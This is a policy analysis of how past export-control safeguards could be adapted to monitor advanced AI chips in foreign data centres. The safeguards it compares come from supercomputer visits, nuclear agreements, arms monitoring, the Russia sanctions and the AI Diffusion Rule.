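The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later used a shorter standard plan, which it published in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. Sites had to keep their logs for two years, and remote "computational access", which BIS defined as the ability to create, load or execute a program, still needed permission. A bank clerk who entered a transaction into an approved program did not have this access. The same distinction could be useful in AI data centres, where a company that rents chips can run any program, while someone who types a question into a chatbot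 can only use a program someone else has installed.

Separate guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, archived in 2004, comes closest to covering cloud customers. If remote users could run any software, each of their sites might have to sign its own addendum to the plan, but a large corporation whose staff used only certain business programs needed just one signature. Under a similar requirement, every large customer of a Johor data centre would make its own promises about who could use the chips and for what.

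In April 2006 BIS removed the separate section on high-performance computers, as set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), but it moved the safeguard plan requirement to another part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In August 2026 the EAR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required the plan for licence applications to send these computers to certain countries. The paragraphs on AI chips, which come immediately after, require a purchase order and the total TPP from the exporter, but not a plan to control who uses the chips.

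### Visits after delivery

The United States relaxed its supercomputer controls in the 1990s, as ordinary computers became faster. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Rules announced in 1995 allowed civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and the Gulf states to receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The seller decided whether a buyer was civilian or military.

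In 1997 a Russian minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had acquired American supercomputers. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said that Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. The laboratory stated on its website that it designed nuclear explosives, according to Johnston. GAO (1998), Congress's auditing agency, counted 17 computers illegally sent to a Russian weapons laboratory. Chinese buyers had meanwhile got around the threshold by buying machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and adding processor boards afterwards.

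Congress responded in the defence law for the 1998 fiscal year, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The law required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries, and to get a licence if any of five agencies objected within ten days. The department also had to visit every such computer after delivery, even if the sale had not needed a licence.

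The advance notices helped the agencies identify some doubtful buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the agencies had objected to 101 of 938 proposed exports in just over a year. The department licensed 16 of those, refused six and returned the other 79 applications without a decision, often because the seller had not supplied enough information about the buyer or its remote users.

The visits went less well, and only about a quarter of those required took place in the first year. Two-person teams made some of them on trips of two or three weeks, and embassy staff made others. They checked serial numbers and security, and asked who had remote access and why.

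| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Outside China, the department checked just over half. It reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its permitted use. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

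A favourable site visit was weak evidence of how a computer was being used. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), GAO said the visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion but "do not verify computer end use".

Four years later the department still had similar problems with its checks on all kinds of controlled goods. It approved 26,340 licences in three years, more than a quarter of them for countries of concern, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). The Arms Control Association reports that officials made 428 visits in those countries, or about one for every 18 licensed shipments. Many inspectors did not know the licence conditions, and informing them better would have helped even without more visits. FreightWaves adds that inspectors lacked the technical training to judge compliance and that the results of the visits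 had little effect on later licensing decisions.

The Commerce Department had warned GAO that faster and cheaper computers would soon make it impossible to visit every machine. GAO replied that the department had no analysis to support this. The government kept raising the threshold, and by March 2001 a seller had to report a delivery only if the computer exceeded 85,000 MTOPS, more than 40 times the original level. BIS will face a similar choice with its limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Keeping the limit will bring smaller customers under the rule with each new generation of chips, while raising it will let restricted-country companies rent more computing without a licence.

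### China's refusals

China refused visits to supercomputer sites on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry and the Commerce Department reached an understanding that was not legally binding. It did not cover the 105 computers that had already arrived since the American law took effect. Another 82 arrived after June without the Chinese end-user certificate that the understanding required for a visit. American officials were partly responsible for the missing certificates, because the United States did not make sellers obtain them until February 1999.

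Visits then became more common. By 2000 the US Department of Commerce had made 100 checks in China, most of them on high-performance computers. But China continued to limit access. In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, the head of BIS, said such visits were routine in more than 85 other countries, according to USINFO (2003), a US government news service. He warned that without progress the United States would license fewer exports to some Chinese companies.

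That warning may have helped. In April 2004 the governments agreed on procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes (*JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions*, 2004). USINFO (2004) reported that the agreement allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections, and that successful checks would make some Chinese companies eligible for more licensed goods. By October, Juster was saying visits had become more routine (USINFO, *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004).

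Even so, two years after the 2004 agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) and China's commerce ministry were still calling for "full implementation". The agreement had come well over six years after the American law, longer than many computers stay useful. A partner government today may be much friendlier than China was, but the United States would be wise to settle the right to visit before the chips leave the factory.

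### How well do the safeguards fit an AI data centre?

Most of the old safeguards have an obvious modern equivalent, but some would be much harder to apply.

| Supercomputer safeguard | Equivalent in an AI data centre | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One guarded building | The same | Well |
| Approval of every user | Customer checks, with named users for large rentals | Well for large customers, poorly for resellers |
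| Limit on monthly processor time | Limit on each customer's chip-hours | Well, since billing records already measure them |
| Quarterly audit by an approved consultant | The same | Well, if enough auditors are available |
| Certification of each program | Monitoring of how customers use the chips | Poorly |
| Maintenance only by the seller | Location software and control over replacement chips | Partly, because chips can run without the seller's help |

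The number of machines matters less for inspections when many of them are at one site. The Qatar deal allows 300,000 chips, hundreds of times the number of computers that Congress wanted inspected in 1998. But those computers were scattered across 19 countries, while one AI data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips, and an inspector can check a random sample of them in a single visit.

The number of customers is a bigger difference. The New Delhi computer belonged to one weather centre with one main purpose. An AI data centre might have 200 customers who each start 50 programs a day. If certifying each program took ten minutes, the operator would need more than 200 full-time staff to do it. The customers would also object to the loss of secrecy.

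In the 1990s, American officials disagreed over whether Cray should sell a shared computer to a network of Israeli universities. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes an official who opposed the sale because "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray thought that a bomb designer would avoid an open network because it might reveal secret work. The Energy Department came to support the sale for a similar reason, judging that weapons work would be easier to hide on smaller computers inside each university. That argument applies less well to AI, because a Chinese company that trains a language model on rented chips may have nothing to hide from the other customers.

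Customers and equipment also change faster now. American security staff watched the same computer at the New Delhi site for years. A cloud company can gain a customer in an afternoon, and Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, so a plan the operator signs at delivery will soon be out of date. The operator would have to update its list of large customers every month or so, and its agreement with the United States would have to cover replacement chips automatically.

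BIS could still reserve the strictest safeguards for the largest tenants. If five tenants rent 80% of a data centre, BIS could require each to sign a plan, name its users and accept a quarterly audit, and leave the operator to make ordinary checks on the other tenants.

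## What do nuclear, space, arms and Russia-related controls show?

The United States tries to control other goods abroad, including reactor fuel, rockets, weapons and the electronics that Russia needs for its war in Ukraine. The nuclear agreements offer the best model for counting chips, and the Russian controls show how quickly pressure on a third country can work. None of these systems offers a ready way to see who is renting computing power in a data centre.

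### Nuclear agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows American companies to export reactors or reactor fuel only to countries with a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review each "123 agreement" and can block it with a joint resolution. The agreement with the UAE took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

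The agreement's terms are public, unlike those of the UAE's chip deals, and the full text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). The agreement runs for 30 years, and its main safeguards continue for as long as any American material or equipment remains in the country.

To prevent diversion, Article 5 bars nuclear material and equipment from leaving the UAE, or passing to an unauthorised person inside it, unless both governments agree. The UAE government made this promise itself, so Washington can hold it responsible for a shipment it failed to stop. US export rules already require permission to re-export a chip, but that duty falls on the companies and people involved.

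In Article 7, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, even for peaceful purposes. The two governments had signed an earlier version in January 2009 and reopened it mainly to add this ban. A flat ban is easier to check than a limit because an inspector who finds an enrichment plant does not have to establish its purpose. A chip agreement could similarly forbid all rentals to restricted-country companies, instead of allowing those below 12,000,000 TPP. That would be simpler to audit, but operators would lose some harmless customers.

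If the UAE seriously violates the agreement, Article 13 lets the United States stop cooperating, demand its goods back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. If the violation was accidental and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so.

No published chip deal includes a right of return. Buying back 35,000 new chips at $30,000 each would cost about $1 billion, though the price would fall quickly as the chips aged. The payment would make it easier for a host government to accept such a clause. But the United States could recover only the chips, and a company in Beijing would keep any model it had already trained on them.

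#### Who inspects?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, inspects all nuclear activities in the UAE, including those that use no American equipment. The UAE must also keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the United States can ask for a report on the stocks covered by the agreement. In a chip partnership, equally broad access would let inspectors into every large data centre in the host country.

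No international agency inspects chips, so the nuclear agreement's backup plan may be a more useful model. If the IAEA stops applying its safeguards, the United States can demand records and send its own inspectors wherever they need to go to account for the nuclear material. The UAE must approve the inspectors but cannot unreasonably refuse them, and its officials can go with them. The UAE accepted American inspectors in principle 17 years ago, for a technology at least as sensitive as AI chips.

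In the agreement, the United States also promised to protect the information it receives and not to withhold consent to gain a commercial advantage. Gulf operators that compete with Microsoft and Amazon might want the same promises before giving it access to their customer files.

#### How material accounting works

Nuclear inspectors check a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

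Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships out 350. It should then have 1,050 kilograms. If inspectors measure 1,048, they have to find out whether somebody took the other 2 kilograms or the measurements were slightly wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and it plans its inspections to detect losses of that size.

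Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because each one has a serial number and can be counted instead of weighed. A data centre that starts with 35,000 chips, receives 5,000 and scraps 150 should have 39,850. If inspectors find 39,810, then 40 are missing, and measurement error cannot be the reason. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes regular chip accounts, cameras and inspections at data centres and chip stores, and surprise inspections elsewhere. It concludes that methods already common in nuclear arms control could reliably verify accounts of AI chips.

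Those accounts would not cover rented computing. Accounting works for uranium because nobody can make a bomb from reactor fuel without moving or changing it. Enrichment also leaves traces, which inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust. A chip that has spent three months training a model for a company in Beijing is still in its rack and carries no mark of the work, so the accounts would show nothing missing.

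An auditor can try to account for chip-hours instead, but has to depend on records made at the time. A uranium inspector who doubts the records can weigh the material again, whereas a past chip-hour leaves nothing to measure, whether it went unused or was used in secret.

#### What nuclear agreements have achieved

The UAE has since become the only Arab country with commercial nuclear power plants, according to NucNet, and it has not enriched uranium. That is a good result, but it was an easy test of the agreement because the UAE had already decided to rely on imported fuel.

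In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared, and some of the secret work took place at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* explains that the gaps exposed by Iraq and North Korea led to the additional protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors broader powers. An audit of declared data centres has the same weakness as the old inspections, because it cannot find servers that a shell company bought and never declared. A chip agreement therefore also needs a way to search undeclared warehouses.

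The United States has recently accepted weaker terms from another partner. In July 2026 it signed a 123 agreement and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Arms Control Today reports that the United States will support Saudi Arabia's decision to develop enrichment and will not require the additional protocol. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the administration had told Congress the bilateral agreement would add safeguards in the most sensitive areas, with IAEA involvement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) calls the terms troubling because Saudi officials have threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon.

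The Saudi terms matter to the UAE because its own nuclear agreement promises terms no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If Saudi Arabia gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on changing its own. A chip partner that accepted strict terms early would want a similar clause, which would make it harder for the United States to make an exception for anyone else. QAI cannot easily compare its terms with G42's, because neither set is public.

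### Launch sites with American-controlled areas

Rocket technology could also help to build a missile. When American companies want to launch from another country, the two governments can sign a technology safeguards agreement, which sets rules for guarding the equipment there. The U.S. Department of State's *Nonproliferation* (2019) records that an agreement with Brazil took effect on 16 December 2019. It covers the Alcântara launch site.

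Afonso writes in *Brazil relaunches its space industry by opening the Alcantara base* that parts of the Alcantara base are open only to American personnel, although the whole base stays under Brazilian jurisdiction. Microsoft might run a data hall inside a Malaysian company's building in a similar way. Microsoft would decide who had a key, but Malaysian law would still apply and the police could still enter with a warrant.

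#### The dispute in Brazil

Brazil took almost 20 years to accept such an arrangement. The two governments signed a first version in April 2000, but it never took effect. SpaceNews attributes this to concern in Brazil's Senate about how little access Brazilian officials would have to American equipment at their own spaceport. *The Discussion in the Brazilian National Congress of the Brazil-USA Agreement* (Monserrat Filho and Leister, 2001) describes the dispute as political as well as legal.

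Left-leaning parties had four main objections, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute:

- Only staff approved by the United States could enter the restricted areas.
- Brazilian customs officers could not inspect American equipment on its way to the base.
- Brazil could not host launches by countries outside an international missile-control group, or by countries that sponsored terrorism.
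- Brazil could not spend its income from the base on acquiring or building rockets.

The last two limited what Brazil could do with its own base and money, and had little to do with guarding American equipment. They made the agreement much easier to attack as a loss of sovereignty.

The 2019 agreement addressed some of these concerns. The Wilson Center describes it as more reciprocal, with both governments controlling access to the restricted areas. But Brasil de Fato's *Brazil signs deal to allow US satellite launch from Alcântara Space Base* (2019) reported continuing concerns about sovereignty when the governments signed it.

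This history matters for chips because Brazil is one of the five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026. The United States would have a better chance of reaching an agreement with Brazil if it asked for joint control of a data hall and left Brazil's other dealings with China out of the text. It should also let Brazilian customs officers inspect American equipment, because they are among the few people who can catch a smuggled server.

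#### What a guarded area cannot stop

Alcântara has hosted few commercial launches, so it offers little evidence of how well the safeguards work. A case from China is more informative. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American company, helped review the failure, and Loral gave the findings to China without a licence. Loral later agreed to pay a $14 million fine. The knowledge passed through meetings and a written report, so physical security at the launch site could not have stopped the transfer.

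In 1998, Congress required Defense Department monitors at most foreign launches of American satellites and made the exporters pay for them. A similar charge on chip exporters could fund inspectors at large data centres without increasing the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget.

An American-controlled data hall would have the same limitation as the launch pad, because its customers use it over a network. It would also need protection for years, whereas a rocket stays at the base for a few weeks.

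### Arms sales

American weapons go to more than 100 countries, and the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to monitor what happens to them. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell directly, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers those the government provides. BIS's end-use checks resemble Blue Lantern most closely, because in both, private companies make the sales and officials can visit before or after shipment.

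#### Blue Lantern

In the 2025 fiscal year, the State Department began more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The department judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable.

| Reason for an unfavourable finding | Cases in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 55 |
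| Officials had damaging information about it or thought it unreliable | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its arrival | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 9 |
| It had no secure storage | 5 |

An unfavourable result usually means that officials had doubts about a buyer, and rarely that they caught a smuggler. In the 2022 fiscal year, 67 of 226 closed Blue Lantern checks were unfavourable. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* notes that officials documented no actual or potential diversion in those 67 cases, and only three unauthorised re-exports.

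Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the checks closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable. The later fall to 27% may show better compliance, but it could also reflect a different choice of cases. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help pick out suspicious applications, so the results do not show how common problems are among all arms exports.

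Blue Lantern also checks very little of the commercial arms trade. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the State Department authorised $226.8 billion of commercial arms sales in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about $580 million for every check. At that rate, Humain's approval for 35,000 chips would lead to about two checks.

BIS can now use the same approach in the five newly listed countries. If a buyer will not cooperate with a visit, BIS can refuse the licence without proving what the buyer planned to do.

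#### Golden Sentry

Under Golden Sentry, a foreign government promises to use American weapons only for agreed purposes, keep them secure and not pass them on without permission. Officials at the American embassy then check that it keeps these promises. For the most sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, they visit every year to assess security and count the items by serial number.

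For everything else, embassy officials must make only one routine check per country every three months. Checking a single item is enough, and officials get no separate funding for the work. Officials in Greece told GAO that they might complete a check after seeing American equipment in a military parade.

Even the yearly counts of closely monitored military aid are sometimes incomplete. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of these items in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel.

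In Ukraine, the share of closely monitored items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) attributes the fall to better American procedures and to counts that the Ukrainians made themselves. Host officials could routinely count chips in the same way, but the United States would need to repeat some of the counts, since a partner that wanted to hide a loss could report that no chips were missing.

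These checks reveal much more about where a weapon is than about how it is used. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats the agency's 2022 finding that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. Officials have learned of some possible violations by other means, including 12 through news reports or social media. Journalists have less to notice when a rented chip is misused, because they cannot photograph an AI model being trained for an unauthorised user.

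A country that substantially violates its promises can lose its right to buy American weapons, which is a severe sanction on paper. In practice, as of February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, and the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO selected 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion of new arms sales to those countries during the investigations.

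In one of the serious incidents, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated. In another case, the State Department responded to a violation by pausing security assistance and redirecting millions of dollars. GAO mainly criticised the department for having no set procedure or deadlines, which meant that similar cases could end very differently.

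A chip agreement could avoid some of this by setting the steps in advance. For example, if an audit found 40 chips missing, the operator might have 14 days to explain the loss before BIS paused new deliveries. Both sides would know what to expect, and officials would have to make a decision to keep chip deliveries going, whereas under Golden Sentry they can keep arms deliveries going by leaving a case open.

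The government is now revising these programmes to speed up arms sales. In February 2026 the White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* ordered new criteria for deciding which weapons need the closer checks, and called for an easier process for passing weapons to third countries. It also created a monitoring group for the State, Commerce and War Departments ("War" is the administration's name for Defense). BIS could use that group to compare information on suspicious buyers and share visits, since a Commerce official and an embassy's military staff may work in the same building.

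#### The AUKUS exemption

Australia and the United Kingdom, partners of the United States in the AUKUS security pact, no longer need most of these licences. In August 2024 the State Department determined that their export controls were comparable to American ones, and from 1 September approved companies and agencies in the three countries could trade most military goods and technology without individual licences. The most sensitive items, set out in an excluded-technology list, still need licences, and exporters need permission to send exempted goods outside the approved group.

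Australia changed its law to help it qualify for the exemption. In 2024 it created new offences, including supplying certain controlled goods from one foreign country to another without a permit after they have left Australia. This resembles the American rule on re-exports, which has no equivalent in most allies' laws. Because of the exemption, Australian police and courts can now act against conduct that previously broke only American law, a result that inspections cannot achieve.

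Malaysia could get a similar offer. If it made operators identify their large customers and punished false declarations, the United States could let approved Malaysian data centres import chips without separate licences. The United States would need to publish the test for qualifying. Australia and Britain have also earned US confidence through decades of close military and intelligence cooperation. A newer partner would have to earn it through audits and prosecutions, because a law shows only that a government has the power to act.

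### Russia since 2022

The controls on Russia do not depend on the buyer's cooperation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and others restricted exports to it under their own laws. They also agreed on a list of 50 "common high-priority" types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, such as computer chips, navigation equipment, bearings and machine tools. The list uses customs codes, so a bank or customs officer in Istanbul can check a shipment against it without expertise in weapons.

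Western inspectors cannot visit Russian missile factories, so the coalition put pressure on the countries through which goods could travel to Russia. Its strongest tool was an American order of December 2023 that threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that banks in Türkiye, the UAE and China then delayed or stopped many Russian payments, and that Russian companies turned to smaller, more expensive banks.

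#### How far did shipments fall?

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms factories needed more of them. Direct sales from the coalition almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to around 75–85%.

An earlier study by S&P Global found a smaller fall. IUMI's summary of the study, *Navigating sanctions evasion*, reports that imports fell 38% in 2022 and rose 10% in 2023, which would leave them about 32% below their 2021 level. The choice of starting point may explain part of the difference, because Russia's imports were unusually high in 2021. S&P Global's *Navigating sanctions evasion* (2024) puts them 21% above their 2020 level.

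Russia has also paid more. In 2025 it paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for the same types of goods, a premium of about 300%. The premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, because Russia got better prices from other suppliers. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these results depend heavily on the method. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same products.

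#### How far did they move to other routes?

Some trade clearly shifted between countries. The S&P Global study found that shipments of the listed goods to Russia rose by 1,083% from Thailand, 200% from India and 60% from Türkiye, while those from Kazakhstan fell by 4%. Trans.INFO, citing the same study, puts Türkiye's rise in 2023 at 314%. S&P Global used both customs statistics and shipping records, which may explain the gap. Half of the goods that Türkiye shipped to Russia in 2023 originally came from other countries, including Germany.

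India shows how quickly a route can open and close. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, traced its sales to Russia in one group of listed electronics:

| Period | India's sales to Russia |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2023 | About $1–10 million |
| June 2024 | $69 million |
| August 2024 | $137 million |
| September 2024 | $7 million |

In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about such payments. Sales kept rising for a month and then fell by 95%. The timing suggests the warning worked, although there could be other causes. Malaysia's sales of listed mechanical parts and similar goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025.

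Kazakhstan is harder to judge. It shares a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border with few checks. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the coalition's lost sales to Russia had moved through the customs union on a large scale. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* cites a report that shipments of some listed goods from Central Asia rose in 2025. Both may be right, because shipments can grow quickly from a small base and still replace little of what Russia lost.

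The UAE supplied roughly 5% of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023, according to an investigation that Risinger and colleagues cite. Later figures are unavailable because the UAE does not publish detailed trade statistics, so outsiders cannot use them to check BIS's praise for the UAE's trade controls.

All these studies miss some smuggling. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022, so researchers rely on what its suppliers report. Hong Kong and China also import so many Western electronics that nobody can pick out the share that goes on to Russia. Ukraine still regularly finds controlled Western parts in Russian weapons.

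#### What carries over to chips?

The Russian case suggests that controls can do real damage without stopping every shipment, and that threatening a bank can work faster than an inspection. BIS already has a related tool, General Prohibition 10, which makes it risky to finance equipment that someone has used illegally. A lender that feared losing its American business might ask an operator in Johor harder questions about its tenants than a customs officer would.

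If governments improved their trade data, it could give earlier warning of chip diversion. Ordinary servers and servers full of advanced chips can share a customs code, so a jump in Malaysia's exports may not involve diversion. A separate code for AI servers would make a sudden rise like India's much easier to spot. Each partner would also have to share its detailed figures with BIS, which matters particularly in the UAE.

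Customs figures would still not cover rented computing. Bank payments might reveal some of it, but the payer could be an innocent-looking company in Singapore.

### The four regimes compared

Nuclear inspectors have the best view of use, because misuse moves or changes the material they count.

| Regime | Inspector | Sanction | Can it see location? | Can it see use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agreements | IAEA, with American inspectors as a backup in the UAE | End of supply and return of the goods, with payment | Yes at declared sites, less well elsewhere | Mostly, through changes in the material and traces in dust |
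| Launch-site agreements | American staff at the site, alongside the host's officials | Loss of access to American rockets and satellites | Yes | Yes inside the guarded area, but not what people share elsewhere |
| Arms monitoring | American officials, sometimes with the partner's own counts | Refused licences or an end to sales, though the government seldom ends them | Usually for the most sensitive items, rarely for the rest | Rarely, and sometimes only through the news |
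| Controls on Russia | Nobody in Russia; customs officers, banks and researchers elsewhere | Blacklisting, prosecution or loss of access to American banking | Partly, through trade data | Only when Ukraine recovers parts from weapons |

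## Can a group of countries do better than separate deals?

Suppose Malaysia makes every large data-centre customer prove who owns it, and Thailand does not. Straitline, the Singapore company that hides its parent in Shenzhen, can then rent its 1,000 H100s near Bangkok instead of in Johor. Section 744.24 applies in both places, but Straitline is less likely to get caught in Thailand. Similarly, a smuggler who finds Malaysian customs too strict can have the next shipment sent to India or the Philippines, neither of which is among the five countries BIS listed in November 2026.

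Separate deals also leave each government with only part of the evidence. Malaysia can inspect the servers, Singapore can read Straitline's ownership records, and the United States can question Nvidia. If Malaysia and Singapore each have an agreement only with Washington, neither has promised to share its evidence with the other.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set common terms for almost the whole world, although no other country had agreed to them. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the 18 countries in the top tier, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips without a limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could expect BIS to refuse them chips. All other countries, from Switzerland to Yemen, were in the middle tier, where BIS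 capped the number of chips each country could import.

BIS set the caps in TPP, so they allowed fewer chips of each new generation. The table gives CSIS's conversions, rounded.

| Limit | In H100s | In B200s | In GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year | 1,700 | 740 | 450 |
| One middle-tier country, through 2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| One company with "national" status, by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | 141,000 | 84,400 |

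The country cap was much less strict than it looked, because neither small purchases nor sales to approved companies counted towards it. Under the small-purchase exception, BIS let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence, so a smuggler with ten shell companies could have collected about 17,000 H100s a year if nobody noticed that the companies were connected.

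The cap was still tight for a country with many unapproved operators. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia would have about 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would have used about 66 megawatts before cooling, or 2% of that capacity.

A government could raise its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House said at the time that countries could double their cap, to about 100,000 H100s, if they aligned their export controls, clean-energy policies and technology security with those of the United States. BIS also "strongly encouraged" companies seeking national status to get an assurance from their government first. The arrangements resembled the Cold War bargain under section 5(k), in which countries outside CoCom got easier licensing in return for stronger controls.

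American companies with universal status could build in the middle tier under a single approval. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and at least three-quarters in the top tier, including the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed that 7% limit.

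The caps were partly a response to weak enforcement. BIS could not watch every data centre, so it tried to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China. But the policy put Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, in the same tier as countries that the United States barely trusts. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might respond by building AI systems that depended less on American technology.

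The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and BIS repealed it in November 2026. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule didn't last long enough to test CSIS's prediction, but it had an obvious weakness as a way to stop diversion. The United States needs Malaysia's consent to see Malaysian customs records, though not to limit shipments there, and a government that feels insulted is less likely to share its records.

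The later deals were not always more generous. Qatar's deal allows QAI to receive up to 100,000 chips through 2028. If they were all GB300s, that would be only about a fifth more than a company with national status could have received by the end of 2027.

### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the Trump administration was considering a replacement that depended on the size of an order instead of the buyer's country. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, the draft had three levels:

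| Size of order, in GB300s or the equivalent | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A simplified process, with some exemptions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, an export licence and information about operations |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, with possible inspections and national-security assurances |

A British buyer would have faced the same conditions as a Malaysian one, which would have removed the complaint about second-class countries. But inspections would have focused on very large buyers, which are few and easy to find, while a shell company could have used the simplified process to order 1,000 GB300s. Those have about as much processing power as 3,800 H100s, five times the current threshold for remote access.

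The administration did not adopt the draft, and by July it no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. The UAE's arrangement has an investment condition similar to the draft's. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE must invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spends on its own projects, and says this "effectively doubled the price of the hardware". That overstates the cost, because the UAE can earn money from what it builds in America.

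### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) records that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the group's founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the UAE joined soon afterwards.

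Ten more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The EU joined at the same summit, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's aims as stronger supply chains and better coordination among allies.

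The founding declaration is mainly about getting enough materials and equipment from reliable suppliers. Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's designers, the equipment used to manufacture it and the port it leaves from may each be in a different country.

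Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the ten countries want to work together to protect sensitive technologies from illicit transfers and unauthorised access. They agreed on a definition that includes components, software and know-how whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Advanced chips would fit that definition, but it is less clear whether the agreement would cover renting them out, because an operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing has authorised the access itself.

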